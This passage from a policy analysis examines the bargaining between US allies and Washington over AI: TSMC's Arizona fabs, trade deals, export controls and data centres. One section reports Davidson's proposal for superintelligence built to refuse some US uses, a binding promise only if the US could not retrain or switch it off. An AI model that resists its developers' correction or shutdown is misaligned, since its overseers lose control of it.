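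| American firms build data centres in allied countries | The American firms, and the ally if it pays for power lines or subsidies | The buildings, the chips and their electricity | The ally, about running data centres but not about building AI models | To the ally at first, then less so as the chips age |
| Allies build their economies and defences on American AI models | The allies | Continued access to the models | American firms, from how customers use the models | To the United States, unless the ally can switch cheaply |
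| Allies go on supplying inputs that the United States may learn to replace | The allied suppliers, in specialised plants at home | The suppliers' American sales, and American chip production until a substitute exists | The United States | To the United States as substitutes improve |

Allied firms' American factories fit Vernon's model most closely, with the firm as the multinational and the United States as the host. A chip maker can't move its American plant home if Washington withholds a promised subsidy. But car makers kept their bargaining power in Mexico by designing new cars elsewhere, and a chip maker can likewise keep its research and newest production process at home.

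With data centres, the American firm is the investor and the ally is the host. In *Cut Off* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggests that allies deliberately use this position by offering American firms cheap electricity in exchange for a contractual right to the best models. If a firm broke the contract, the ally could cut the power and leave it with an idle building. However, allies may bargain away this advantage before construction starts. Tech Policy Press' *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* points out that countries compete for the same projects, and that a government offering discounted power and a tax holiday gives the investor the value of its scarce sites.

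An ally that relies on American models can become exposed without any foreign investment, as it retrains staff, rewrites software and reorganises its armed forces around one supplier's AI. *Import Imperatives* (Leicht, 2026) describes three levels of risk: the supplier can raise its prices, ration access when computing capacity is short, or cut the ally off. An ally can't stockpile AI as it can oil, so a cut-off would do immediate harm. Software that lets the ally switch between models protects it if one supplier raises its prices, but not if the US government restricts every American supplier.

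The supply of inputs mainly involves the learning effect. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Leicht, in *Forging a Pax Silica* (2025), warns that if ASML shared enough know-how for American firms to build these machines, the Netherlands would give up its advantage. Allies have already seen Chinese companies learn to make machinery that China used to import. Leicht also describes what amounts to a hold-up problem, in which an ally won't dare to expand if it expects American demand to collapse once the United States has its own factories. The United States then gets less of the input in the years when it has no substitute.

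### The argument for bargaining early

Several writers on AI conclude that allies should seek terms soon. Tom Davidson sets out a plan for doing so in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. He thinks American companies will probably develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the United States could then dominate the world economically and militarily. For now the United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China, and Davidson wants them to use that leverage while they have it.

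In the first stage of the plan, allies keep as much economic and military power as they can, mainly by securing access to frontier models, the most capable in existence, on the same commercial terms as American companies. This access might be enough to keep them prosperous if AI companies capture only a small part of the gains from their technology, as makers of general-purpose technologies often do, and if most of the gains arise outside the United States, where most of the world's factories and skilled workers are.

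The second stage is a fallback in which allies would use their remaining leverage to have superintelligence designed so that it refuses to help the United States crush them. In the Forethought essay, Davidson acknowledges that this promise would be binding only if the United States could not retrain the AI, switch it off or build a stronger one, which would mean permanently handing military and political power to a machine. Allies would also find the promise very hard to verify. Davidson still wants them to start pushing for it now, because they will have less leverage once the United States has pulled further ahead.

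In January 2025, Leicht similarly advised middle powers to find a bottleneck, something scarce that AI development needs or that limits AI's practical benefits, and trade it for access and protection. He urged them to do this as early as possible because the terms would get worse as AI got bigger. He later added a political reason to act early: a government can more easily make a deal affecting 1 percent of its economy than one affecting 20 percent. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) likewise recommends trading specialised capabilities for guaranteed long-term access.

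### Losing power by committing or by falling behind

Arguments for bargaining early can confuse two claims about why an ally loses bargaining power. The obsolescing bargain model covers only the first, that the ally loses power because it has committed itself. The second is that the leader grows stronger, whatever the ally does.

Suppose cooperation is worth 100 a year in total. Without it, the ally could get 30 and the United States 40. If they split the remaining 30 evenly, the ally receives 45. Once the ally commits, it loses some of its alternatives, so the minimum it will accept falls from 30 to 10. Growth gives the United States better alternatives, so its minimum rises from 40 to 60. The table shows what the ally receives.

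| | US minimum stays at 40 | US minimum rises to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Ally holds back | 45 | 35 |
| Ally commits | 35 | 25 |

The test is whether an ally that delays committing keeps its bargaining power. It does if the United States doesn't grow, but if the United States grows, the ally's power falls from 45 to 35 even though it has committed nothing. Holding back still spares the ally a loss of 10 a year, but waiting can't bring its power back to 45.

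In that situation, the ally would like to settle early. But no court would stop the United States from reopening a deal signed at 45 once its own alternatives improved, so the ally also needs something that will make the United States keep the deal.

The Forethought essay urges allies to act soon because of the leader's growth, so it is not making an obsolescing bargain argument. Several of the steps it recommends are themselves commitments. It advises allies to adopt American AI widely, host data centres and invest in AI companies, on the theory that these companies would then lose more by cutting them off. Making the other side dependent can work, as it did for the car makers whose Mexican suppliers and workers came to rely on them. But wide adoption also makes the ally dependent, so it helps only if the company would have more trouble replacing the ally's business than the ally would have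 replacing the company's models.

Leicht gives a good reason to doubt this. Serving each additional customer takes a lot of computing capacity, which AI companies are short of, so a company that drops one country can sell the same capacity to another. Hosting data centres looks like the better commitment for an ally, since it adds computing capacity.

In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) argues for delaying the choice between the American and Chinese technology systems, using South Korea as an example. Choosing involves large sunk costs in standards and supply chains, and more than half of South Korea's chip exports went to China in 2024. After the United States restricted exports of chip-making equipment to China in 2022, South Korea obtained waivers for the plants that Samsung and SK Hynix already had there. Tran treats the waivers as options that gave South Korea more time before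 an irreversible decision.

But Washington could revoke the waivers, and in mid-2025 it signalled that it might. South Korea had preserved some freedom by putting off choosing a side, but its companies had already sunk money into plants in China, which still gave Washington leverage. The case also provides no evidence of what South Korea would have obtained by committing sooner.

Waiting can even increase an ally's power if the leader's rivals catch up, as it did for India once new computer suppliers let it do without IBM. Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo from a workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment, treats it as unsettled whether allies will have similar alternatives in AI. A few American companies may pull far ahead, or models that anyone can download may remain good enough for most purposes. Delay would hurt an ally in the first case but do fairly little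 harm in the second.

### Inputs that become easier to replace but more valuable

An ally can gain power from an input even while substitutes for it improve. Suppose the input is worth 50 a year more to the United States than the best substitute. If that premium erodes by 30 percent a year, it is 24.5 after two years. But if the quantity the United States needs also doubles every year, the total premium rises to 98. With demand growing at a yearly rate g, the premium after t years is

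50 × (0.7 × (1 + g))^t

The premium holds steady if demand grows by about 43 percent a year, and rises if demand grows faster.

Leicht claims that scarce inputs become more valuable as AI does, which is the case of rising demand. He expects AI to multiply the output of existing industry. If it tripled what any factory could produce, an ally whose factories now add 10 units to the alliance's output would add 30. AI might also help the United States expand its own industry, but he doubts that the country could easily outpace its allies in industrial growth while spending so heavily on AI.

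*Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026) accepts that no bottleneck lasts forever. If demand in the example doubled for two years and then levelled off, the premium would drop from 98 to about 69 and then 48, slightly below where it started. The ally would do best to bargain near the peak, but it can't reliably tell when that is.

The premium also affects how long a deal lasts. Suppose the United States gives up 30 a year by granting the ally access, because American firms could use the same computing capacity. If demand is flat, the premium is 35 after one year, and the United States still gains from the deal. After two years the premium is 24.5, and the United States would rather end the deal, no matter how early the ally signed it. If demand keeps doubling, the United States has a growing reason to keep the deal.

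The Forethought essay suggests a drastic way to hold the United States to a deal after it stops needing the allies' chips. Allies would demand "kill switches" on American data centres, making the centres hostages that the allies could destroy if Washington withdrew access. But the United States would have to agree while it still needed the allies, accepting a permanent military vulnerability in exchange for a supply of chips it hoped to replace.

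Even a rising premium doesn't guarantee better terms, because the ally's need for AI may rise faster. Suppose the United States gains 50 a year from the ally's input and the ally gains 40 a year from American models, after all costs. To split the total evenly, the United States has to pay the ally 5. Two years later, the input is worth 98 to the United States and the models are worth 160 to the ally. An even split now leaves each side with 129, so the ally has to give the United States 31, in money or concessions. The ally is much better off than before, but it now has to make a transfer instead of receiving one. Leicht can therefore be right both that bottlenecks become more valuable and that the terms get worse.

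Using a bottleneck as a threat may also speed up its replacement. Stanford's memo warns that a country might be able to make such a threat only once before its customers or suppliers diversify. That limit seems too strict where replacement takes years. *Pax Silica*, from the Hungarian foreign-policy institute HIIA, describes how China tightened export controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics, in both April and October 2025 and used them to force tariff compromises from Washington. But unlike many allies, China does not depend on American protection.

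### Military protection, linked issues and American firms

Unlike Anaconda in Chile, the United States protects several of the countries that now want its AI, so an ally that rejects its terms may risk more than access to models. In the example where the ally could get 30 without a deal, suppose it would also lose protection worth 20 by refusing. Its minimum falls to 10 and it receives 35, the same as if it had already committed itself to American AI. In a sense, the ally made a similar commitment decades earlier when it built its defences around an American guarantee.

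Protecting allies also serves American interests. Leicht suggests that a country hosting American military bases or providing key exports may have enough leverage to obtain models without building large data centres. In these talks, the bases help whichever side could more easily do without them.

Other disputes also affect negotiations over AI. In December 2025 the United States stopped carrying out a technology agreement with the United Kingdom, apparently to get concessions on unrelated trade matters. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that Washington had brought food safety standards into the talks. An ally's terms on AI can therefore get worse even when neither side's position in AI has changed, which makes the obsolescing bargain harder to identify.

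The AI leader consists of a government and several companies with different interests. The companies want customers and computing capacity, while the government can forbid them to sell. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht advises allies to make their deals with the companies, which would have a reason to lobby Washington for exemptions. This strategy resembles Kennecott's effort to give outsiders a stake in its Chilean mine. Leicht expects the strategy to work better for models already on the open American market than for those that Washington restricts for security reasons.

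Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* is more pessimistic. It argues that the American military and AI industry are becoming a single system, citing agreements to put seven companies' technology on the Pentagon's classified networks. When the AI company Anthropic came into conflict with the US government, it could obtain an injunction from an American court, which a foreign military customer could not do. Anthropic's dispute suggests that the companies and the government do not yet act as one, but if they come to, allies will no longer be able to play one company against another, as India did with computer makers.

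### China as an outside option

The Forethought essay treats China as the only other source of frontier AI. If Washington refused access and Beijing offered it, allies should be willing to buy Chinese models and to sell China the chips and chipmaking equipment they now sell to the United States. Buying from China would raise the minimum an ally would accept in a deal with the United States. Selling to China would lower the minimum the United States would accept, because it would lose those supplies and face a stronger rival. Davidson concedes this is far outside what politicians would currently consider.

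Writers disagree about how good the Chinese alternative is. In *The Awareness Gap* (2025), Leicht warned that China might offer AI infrastructure to countries that had failed to prepare, locking them into its technology. In February 2026, he wrote that downloadable models were usually a generation behind the best, and that China might stop releasing them once other countries depended on them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (September 2026) described China's downloadable models as near the frontier and very cheap to obtain.

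A country still needs chips to run these models, and China may not be able to supply them in large numbers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* put China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 15 percent in May 2025, compared with about 75 percent for the United States.

Washington is also trying to make the Chinese option harder to use. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, had 24 signatories by September 2026. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter that would tell countries they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. Reuters, which reported on the draft, could not establish whether the department would send it. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and a Chinese AI organisation, but it is not an American treaty ally.

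The value of the Chinese option to an ally depends on how the United States would respond. In the earlier example, suppose Chinese AI raised the ally's payoff without a US deal from 30 to 50. The ally would then receive 55 from the United States instead of 45. But if US retaliation would reduce the ally's payoff by 25, the Chinese option would be worth only 25, less than the 30 the ally could get without it, and a threat to use it would not be believable. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would find it especially hard to make such a threat believable because they rely on the United States to protect them from China.

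Brookings advises allies against using their exports to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It suggests keeping downloadable models as a fallback in case the United States restricts access to its own. An ally that runs such a model on its own computers has improved its outside option without threatening to change sides. Nobody can take back a downloaded model, although the ally will need newer ones to keep up.

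## Allied chip making and the United States, 2019 to 2026

The main test of Vernon's model among allied firms' American factories is the group of chip factories, or fabs, that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is building in Arizona. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, including nearly every important AI chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ongoing trade war has TSMC and Taiwan stuck*. A fab costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build. If the model holds, the United States should have offered TSMC good terms at the start and should ask for more as the fabs go up.

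### TSMC's plans for Arizona

TSMC announced one fab near Phoenix in May 2020 and has raised its plans five times since. Global Construction Review gives the early totals, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) gives the later ones up to July 2026. In the table, "packaging" means joining finished chips and memory into a working unit.

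| Announced | Planned total | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | One fab |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | A second fab |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | A third fab |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | Four more fabs |
| December 2026 | $365 billion | Plans for a 900-acre southern campus |

The last increase is the least certain. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) calls $365 billion a potential total. Wei, TSMC's chairman, announced it at a ceremony on 4 December, but formal statements from the company and the US government that day still listed $265 billion (EconoTimes, *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion*, 2026).

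The early terms were generous, as Vernon would have expected. The Biden administration awarded TSMC a $6.6 billion grant, worth about a tenth of the company's $65 billion plan, and made another $5 billion available in loans. In return, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses the grant programme, TSMC agreed not to buy back its shares for five years, with some exceptions. The Trump administration relied more on tariffs and tariff threats, and the plan grew much faster.

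TSMC has not yet spent most of the $265 billion it has pledged, so most of it is not yet a sunk cost. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC wins approval for US$20 billion investment in Arizona unit* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Taiwan's government had approved $44 billion for the company's American operations, or 17 percent of the pledge. This figure is only a rough guide to TSMC's sunk costs, because the company may not have spent all of the approved money and can also pay for construction with American grants and loans.

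Construction has moved more slowly than the announcements. By mid-2026 TSMC had built two of its first six fabs and was working on the third, according to CommercialSearch's *TSMC Advances $165B Investment Plan With New Capital Injection*. The first fab began volume production in late 2024. TSMC postponed the opening of the second from 2026 to 2027 or 2028, TechSpot reported. Asked in July 2026 whether TSMC would invest the newest $100 billion over three years or five, Wei said the schedule depended mostly on the market and customer demand.

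### What Washington could hold hostage

That loose schedule protects TSMC. If we treat the $44 billion as sunk, the company can still withhold $221 billion of the $265 billion plan, or five dollars for every dollar sunk. A government that imposed worse terms on the existing fabs would put the rest at risk. This protection weakens as TSMC builds: once it has spent $200 billion, it will have 33 cents left to withhold for every dollar sunk. TSMC raised its plans twice in 2026, in effect adding to the future investment it can withhold. Eden and Molot thought such additions could keep a firm's bargain from decaying at all.

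But TSMC would also lose by stopping. North American companies provide about three-quarters of its revenue, and Wei attributed the July increase to "strong multiyear demand from our leading U.S. customers", as Fortune (2026) reported. The Commerce Department attributed the increase to the January trade deal between the United States and Taiwan. If Wei is right, TSMC would have built many of these fabs anyway. They would then be weak evidence of American pressure, and a threat to cancel them would be hard to believe.

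The United States would gain little by seizing the fabs. Chip makers replace their leading production process every two or three years, and TSMC develops its processes in Taiwan, so a seized fab would soon fall behind, like the fast-ageing plant in the hold-up example. New conditions on subsidies and tariffs are a more realistic danger.

Intel's experience shows what such conditions might look like. In August 2025 the US government converted grants for the American chip maker into a 10 percent stake in the company. Intel had won the grants on other terms, and its fabs were already standing or under construction. A White House official said the government had no similar plans for large companies expanding their American investments. AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Needs Reassurances on Semiconductor Reshoring* counts TSMC among these companies. If so, TSMC is safest from a similar conversion while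 it keeps expanding in the United States.

The United States has used access to its market as leverage more than its hold over the fabs. Like Mexico with the car makers, it can deny customers to a firm that has built nothing in the country. In January 2026 it put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow range of advanced chips, but exempted those for American data centres. As a result, $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units entered the country almost untaxed in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). A tariff on those imports would have hurt TSMC, but it would also have raised the cost of American AI.

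Washington has continued to threaten chip tariffs. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials were due to complete a review of the exemption by 1 July but had not published it by late August. In September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted a broad chip tariff that would spare companies committed to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). A company could qualify for that exemption by promising to manufacture there, but it would presumably have to keep building to stay exempt.

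### Taiwan's deal and the Supreme Court

Taiwan and the United States reached their trade deal on 15 January 2026. The United States agreed to cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 percent. Taiwanese companies were to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government was to provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees for further investment. Thompson Hine (2026), a law firm, took these terms from an official fact sheet because the governments had not released the full text.

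The commonly reported figure of $500 billion overstates what Taiwan gave because it includes guarantees, which cost the government money only if borrowers fail to repay. According to Tom's Hardware, it also includes the $100 billion that TSMC had announced in March 2025. If TSMC's July 2026 increase also counts, TSMC alone has already promised $200 billion of the $250 billion in direct investment.

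The guarantees do expose Taiwan's taxpayers to losses. Kennecott spread its Chilean risk among outsiders, but if an American fab with a Taiwanese guarantee failed, the loss would stay in Taiwan.

In return, Taiwanese companies building American fabs can import chips without paying the chip tariff, up to 2.5 times the capacity they are adding. The allowance falls to 1.5 times once a fab is finished, which gives TSMC another reason to keep starting new fabs. The reduction would not break a promise, because TSMC knew about it in advance.

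Taiwan's opposition parties objected that the government had negotiated under the threat of tariffs and without proper consultation. They also complained that Taiwan got the same 15 percent tariff rate as other countries even though it was offering its most valuable industry. The duty-free chip allowance may be worth more than the general tariff cut, which would weaken that complaint.

Taiwan had promised investment in exchange for a lower US tariff rate, and the two sides signed a detailed agreement on 12 February 2026. Eight days later the US Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that President Trump could not use an emergency-powers law to impose tariffs. TechInsights' *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) points out that the agreement's tariff schedule relied on that law.

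Taiwan could have used the ruling to bargain again. But Trump immediately announced a 10 percent tariff on all countries under a different law, raised it to 15 percent a day later and threatened further measures, Focus Taiwan reported. That law allows such tariffs for only 150 days. In early March Taiwan's premier was still waiting for the US government to say whether the agreement stood, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Taiwan's legislature had not approved the agreement, and the Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, doubted that the ruling party could pass it unchanged.

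Washington then replaced its earlier tariffs with new ones on other legal grounds. On 24 July it imposed duties on 60 economies for failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. The rate for some Taiwanese goods was 10 percent, which Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said was not final (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026)). In November the Office of the US Trade Representative accused 14 economies of building too much factory capacity and proposed further tariffs. Taiwan's would go up to 15 percent, with exemptions for chips, computers and servers, but the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN reports that the office kept an alternative of up to 25 percent. Public hearings start on 25 January 2027.

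So far the United States has stayed within the general tariff rate it promised Taiwan. It changed the legal basis because it lost in court, not because of TSMC's sunk costs, so this is not an obsolescing bargain. But Taiwan is less secure than it seemed in January, because Washington could now cite two official findings against Taiwan to justify a higher rate.

### What Japan and South Korea promised

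Japan pledged $550 billion of investment in the United States in July 2025, and South Korea pledged $350 billion about a week later. The United States set a 15 percent tariff rate for each country in return. Unlike TSMC's fabs, these were promises by governments, and much of the money was to go into industries other than chips.

In a memorandum of September 2025, Japan accepted terms that a copper company investing abroad would have refused. The US president chooses the projects. The two countries share the proceeds equally until Japan has received an agreed amount, after which the United States takes 90 percent. If Japan declines to fund a project, the United States may raise tariffs on Japanese goods. The United States obtained these terms at the outset, when Vernon expected a host country to be weakest, because it could threaten Japan's existing exports and the Japanese factories that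 depend on them.

The first project is a gas-fired power station near Portsmouth, Ohio, with a capacity of 9.2 gigawatts. The U.S. Department of Commerce puts its planned cost at $33 billion, or 6 percent of Japan's pledge. Once the station is running, it will give the United States much more leverage over Japan than a fab would, because it can operate for decades without new Japanese technology.

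South Korea got better protection by bargaining for longer. Under terms agreed in November 2025, it will invest $200 billion in cash and $150 billion in shipbuilding. The cash payments are capped at $20 billion a year, so they will take at least ten years. South Korea can stop if Washington breaks its side of the deal, much as Imperial Oil could stop between the stages of its tar sands project.

The United States can make a similar threat. In January 2026 Trump said he would raise the tariff on South Korean goods to 25 percent because South Korea's parliament had not approved the deal. In November the Trade Representative proposed adding up to 2.5 percentage points to a 12.5 percent forced-labour tariff, which would keep the total within the agreed 15 percent (The Korea Times, *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling*, 2026). The rate could still rise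 to 25 percent if talks fail or South Korea does not meet its commitments (Lee, *Korea challenges US claims of state-led manufacturing overcapacity*, 2026).

Washington is mainly using this threat to get South Korea to keep its promise, not to demand more after it has paid. The hostage effect will only be properly tested when one of these allies has spent most of the money it promised and the United States wants something else. Samsung has already sunk a great deal into a Texas fab costing more than $40 billion, but it began that project years before the 2025 pledge.

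### Can Americans learn to replace TSMC?

The learning effect may be weaker in Arizona than in Chile's mines, because Americans who work in TSMC's fabs are learning to run only one generation of its process. They would also have to develop the next generation to replace the company.

Arizona's chip making was still well behind Taiwan's in 2025, according to AmCham Taiwan. Taiwan had begun making 3-nanometre chips in 2022, but observers did not expect Arizona to make them until 2028. (Smaller numbers denote newer processes.) TSMC has sent many Taiwanese engineers to Arizona to train local staff, and though it called the arrangement temporary, it has become nearly permanent, according to Tom's Hardware. The company said the area had too few skilled workers, and Taiwanese practices such as twelve-hour shifts fitted badly with American labour law.

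More Taiwanese engineers may not want to move to the United States. Chang Kuo-chi, a historian of engineering at National Taiwan University, told AmCham Taiwan that some would now see a job there as a step down. Honghong Tinn, who has written a history of Taiwan's computer industry, doubts that the United States can soon reproduce the quality-control skills that keep a fab working. These are reasons to expect the United States to acquire the skills slowly, but they don't rule it out. Skilled workers can change employers, and Intel, which the US government now partly owns, would be an obvious choice.

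Suppliers are moving too. The January deal's credit guarantees are meant to help build a full chip supply chain in the United States, and TSMC's plan includes an Arizona research centre. A chemicals firm that follows TSMC to Phoenix can also sell to Intel. The United States might therefore learn more from the suppliers around the fabs than from the fabs.

TSMC and Taiwanese officials have repeatedly said that the most advanced research will stay in Taiwan, and TSMC plans 13 more leading-edge and packaging plants there (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona*, 2026). Trump said in December 2026 that the new Arizona fab would be the first in the world to make 1.4-nanometre chips (EconoTimes, *Trump Says TSMC’s Planned Arizona Investment Will Reach $365 Billion*, 2026). If TSMC started its newest process in Arizona, it would give up much of the advantage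 of keeping its technology at home. It would still own the process, but its most experienced engineers would have to be in the United States.

### The silicon shield

Taiwan has another reason to worry about the Arizona fabs. Many people think the world's need for Taiwan's chips deters China from attacking and gives the United States a reason to defend Taiwan, an idea known as the silicon shield. Moving production to Arizona can therefore benefit the shareholders of TSMC, which owns the fabs, while weakening the Taiwanese state's bargaining position. Vernon's model can't account for this conflict of interest because it leaves out the investor's home government.

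Critics in Taiwan argue that the United States will have less reason to come to its aid once it can make advanced chips itself. American officials have said they want about 40 percent of advanced production in the United States. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took this to mean 40 percent of new capacity, a much smaller amount. Taiwan's economics minister wants to keep 85 percent of advanced capacity at home in 2030 and 80 percent in 2036, so the government also expects some decline.

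Pollard and Brown (2026), in *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona*, estimate that TSMC's working fab in Arizona can process up to 24,000 wafers a month, only about 2.3 percent of the world's projected advanced output for 2026. The fab uses an older process and costs more to run than fabs in Taiwan. TSMC's advanced packaging plant in Arizona is not due to open until 2029. Pollard and Brown cite a Bloomberg Economics estimate that a war over Taiwan would cost the world economy $10 trillion, largely because of lost chips.

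Growing demand may preserve Taiwan's silicon shield for longer than production shares suggest, because Taiwan can lose market share while others come to need its chips more. Suppose the United States now uses 100 units of advanced chips a year and makes 2 of them, so it gets 98 from abroad. If it used 300 units in 2032 and made 28 percent of them, it would have to get 216 from abroad.

But the United States may not need to replace all those imports to feel safer. Pollard and Brown defend the Arizona fabs as insurance against a crisis that would paralyse industry and the military. The armed forces use only a small fraction of all chips, so a few secure fabs could meet their needs even while a war over Taiwan ruined much of the civilian economy. The first American fabs may therefore weaken the shield more than later ones.

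Nobody can measure how much the shield has deterred China. The United States had reasons to protect Taiwan before chips mattered. In 1979, eight years before TSMC was founded, Congress passed the law that governs arms sales to the island. AmCham Taiwan reports the more hopeful view that a modest American supply would ease Washington's fear of dependence without making Taiwan dispensable. That seems right for the rest of this decade, but the answer for the 2030s depends on whether TSMC keeps its newest processes in Taiwan.

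### Lithography, optics, materials and memory

Other allies have kept their most important chip industries at home, so their bargaining power depends mainly on how hard their products are to replace.

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which the most advanced chips require. It depends on the German company Zeiss for the mirrors that focus the light, and these are a large part of what makes the machines difficult to build. ASML and its partners needed about twenty years to bring EUV from early research to mass production, so an American rival would probably need many years even with generous funding.

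Materials can be easier to replace. In 2019, Japan restricted exports of three chip-making chemicals to South Korea during a political dispute. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, notes that South Korea responded by building up its own producers. It made more progress with hydrogen fluoride, which is used for cleaning and etching, than with the most advanced photoresists, light-sensitive coatings in which Japanese firms still lead. By the time Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, South Korea had already found ways to buy less from Japan.

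South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI processors. The third producer, Micron, is American, so the United States has the know-how and mainly lacks capacity. South Korea's bargaining power therefore comes from a shortage that new fabs could relieve within several years. SK Hynix is also building a packaging plant for this memory in Indiana, which will move some of the skills to the United States.

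### Export controls on Dutch and Japanese equipment

The Netherlands and Japan have already had to bargain with Washington over these industries. After American lobbying in 2019, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence to send an EUV machine to China. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of chip-making equipment to China, and wanted the two allies to do the same so that Dutch and Japanese companies would not make those sales instead. They agreed in January 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands put controls on some of ASML's older but still advanced machines in September.

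The two allies gave up some sales and risked Chinese retaliation. At first, though, ASML's sales in China rose, from about €3 billion in 2022 to about €10 billion in 2024, as Chinese firms bought machines that the rules still allowed, often in a hurry. The controls will reduce sales more in the long run if they push China to develop its own equipment. Both governments also had their own worries about China's military, so they did not accept these losses and risks only as a favour to Washington.

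The allies mostly received relief from American rules. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology or software, even if they never enter the country. Another rule covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of American parts. In October 2023, the United States reduced that share to zero for some lithography machines. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in California, so it can't easily ignore such rules. When the United States extended its controls on foreign equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own.

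These rules weaken an ally's outside option. Suppose sales to China are worth 10 a year to the Netherlands, and the United States could block 6 of that on its own. The Netherlands would save only 4 by refusing to cooperate. If Washington then retaliated and that cost the Netherlands 5, the Netherlands would have done better to agree. But the United States also has a reason to limit its rules, because each extension encourages foreign firms to design products without American parts.

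guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, concludes that ASML gave the Netherlands almost no leverage and instead attracted more American pressure. The United States could threaten the country in security, finance and trade, where the Netherlands had no comparable reply. This is probably too strong, since the exemption was worth something and the Dutch controls came later and were narrower than Washington wanted. But the case does show how little an irreplaceable product helps a country that dares not withhold it.

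### Pax Silica and the choice between coalitions

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica to bring allied suppliers into one group. The nonbinding framework gives members access to shared investment projects and encourages them to coordinate export controls, according to The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*. Japan and South Korea joined early, and the European Union followed in late June 2026, after France initially opposed it.

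An ally gives up little just by joining a non-binding group, because it can leave. The draft State Department letter on exclusive membership, which Reuters reported in August 2026, would change this. It calls the Pax Silica declaration a commitment and includes the warning, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The letter is addressed to 35 countries that had signed a looser American statement on AI in June.

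The immediate target was a rival Chinese organisation, but the letter does not name China. Brookings notes that its wording could also cover an independent project among Japan, South Korea and Europe. In that case, allies would give up an outside option without a binding promise from the United States in return. Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, argued that the letter might do Washington more harm than good, since alliances and incentives change. The draft letter is better evidence of what some officials want than of American policy.

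### Pooling allied inputs

Several writers suggest that allies should bargain together. guywj proposes a coalition that would use its members' chip inputs, energy and industrial data to gain access to the best American models. guywj takes a list of assets from the investor Judith Dada: Dutch lithography, South Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British security expertise. Liu favours small coalitions of countries with complementary strengths.

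Acting together adds little to the damage allies could do, because the loss of EUV machines alone would eventually stop the expansion of advanced chip making. It would mainly help them withstand retaliation. Suppose each of four allies wants better terms worth 10 a year, and American retaliation would cost 25. An ally acting alone would lose 15 overall. If all four act together and the United States can still do only 25 of damage in total, they gain 15 between them.

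Washington could aim all the retaliation at one member, which would lose 15 while the other three gained 10 each. To keep that member in the group, the others would have to pay it at least 15. If the United States could inflict damage of 25 on every member at once, the four would lose 60 in total. The November 2026 tariff proposal, which covered 14 economies on a single day, suggests that Washington can punish many partners at once, although American buyers would bear part of the cost.

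Brookings expects the United States to react even to mild cooperation. It could attach conditions to exports of AI chips, tighten cloud contracts, put tariffs on chip equipment or use its military relationships to discourage members. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips and would be an easy target. Brookings therefore wants allies to pool money, computing capacity and public purchasing rather than threaten to withhold exports.

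guywj accepts that the United States might pick off the members one at a time, but argues that trying would cost far less than the $500 billion that Leicht estimates for building a frontier AI company outside the United States. If the coalition failed, its members would have lost little money. They could still lose bargaining power, as Japan did with South Korea, if the attempt persuaded Washington to pay for substitutes.

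## American data centres on allied soil, 2023 to 2026

TSMC's Arizona factories expose Taiwanese investment to pressure from the US government. When an American company builds a data centre in an allied country, the ally is the host, and Vernon's model predicts that the ally will gain bargaining power once the site is running. How much it gains depends on what the company would lose by leaving.

### What is sunk in a data centre

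Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, calculates that a 200-megawatt (MW) campus for training AI models costs $8.2 billion at American prices. Such a campus draws about as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes.

| Part | Cost | If the American company leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre building | $2.2 billion | Stays, and another operator could use it |
| Substations, power lines and grid connection | $0.4 billion | Stay |
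| Chips, servers, networking and storage | $5.6 billion | Movable if the host allows it, but out of date within a few years |

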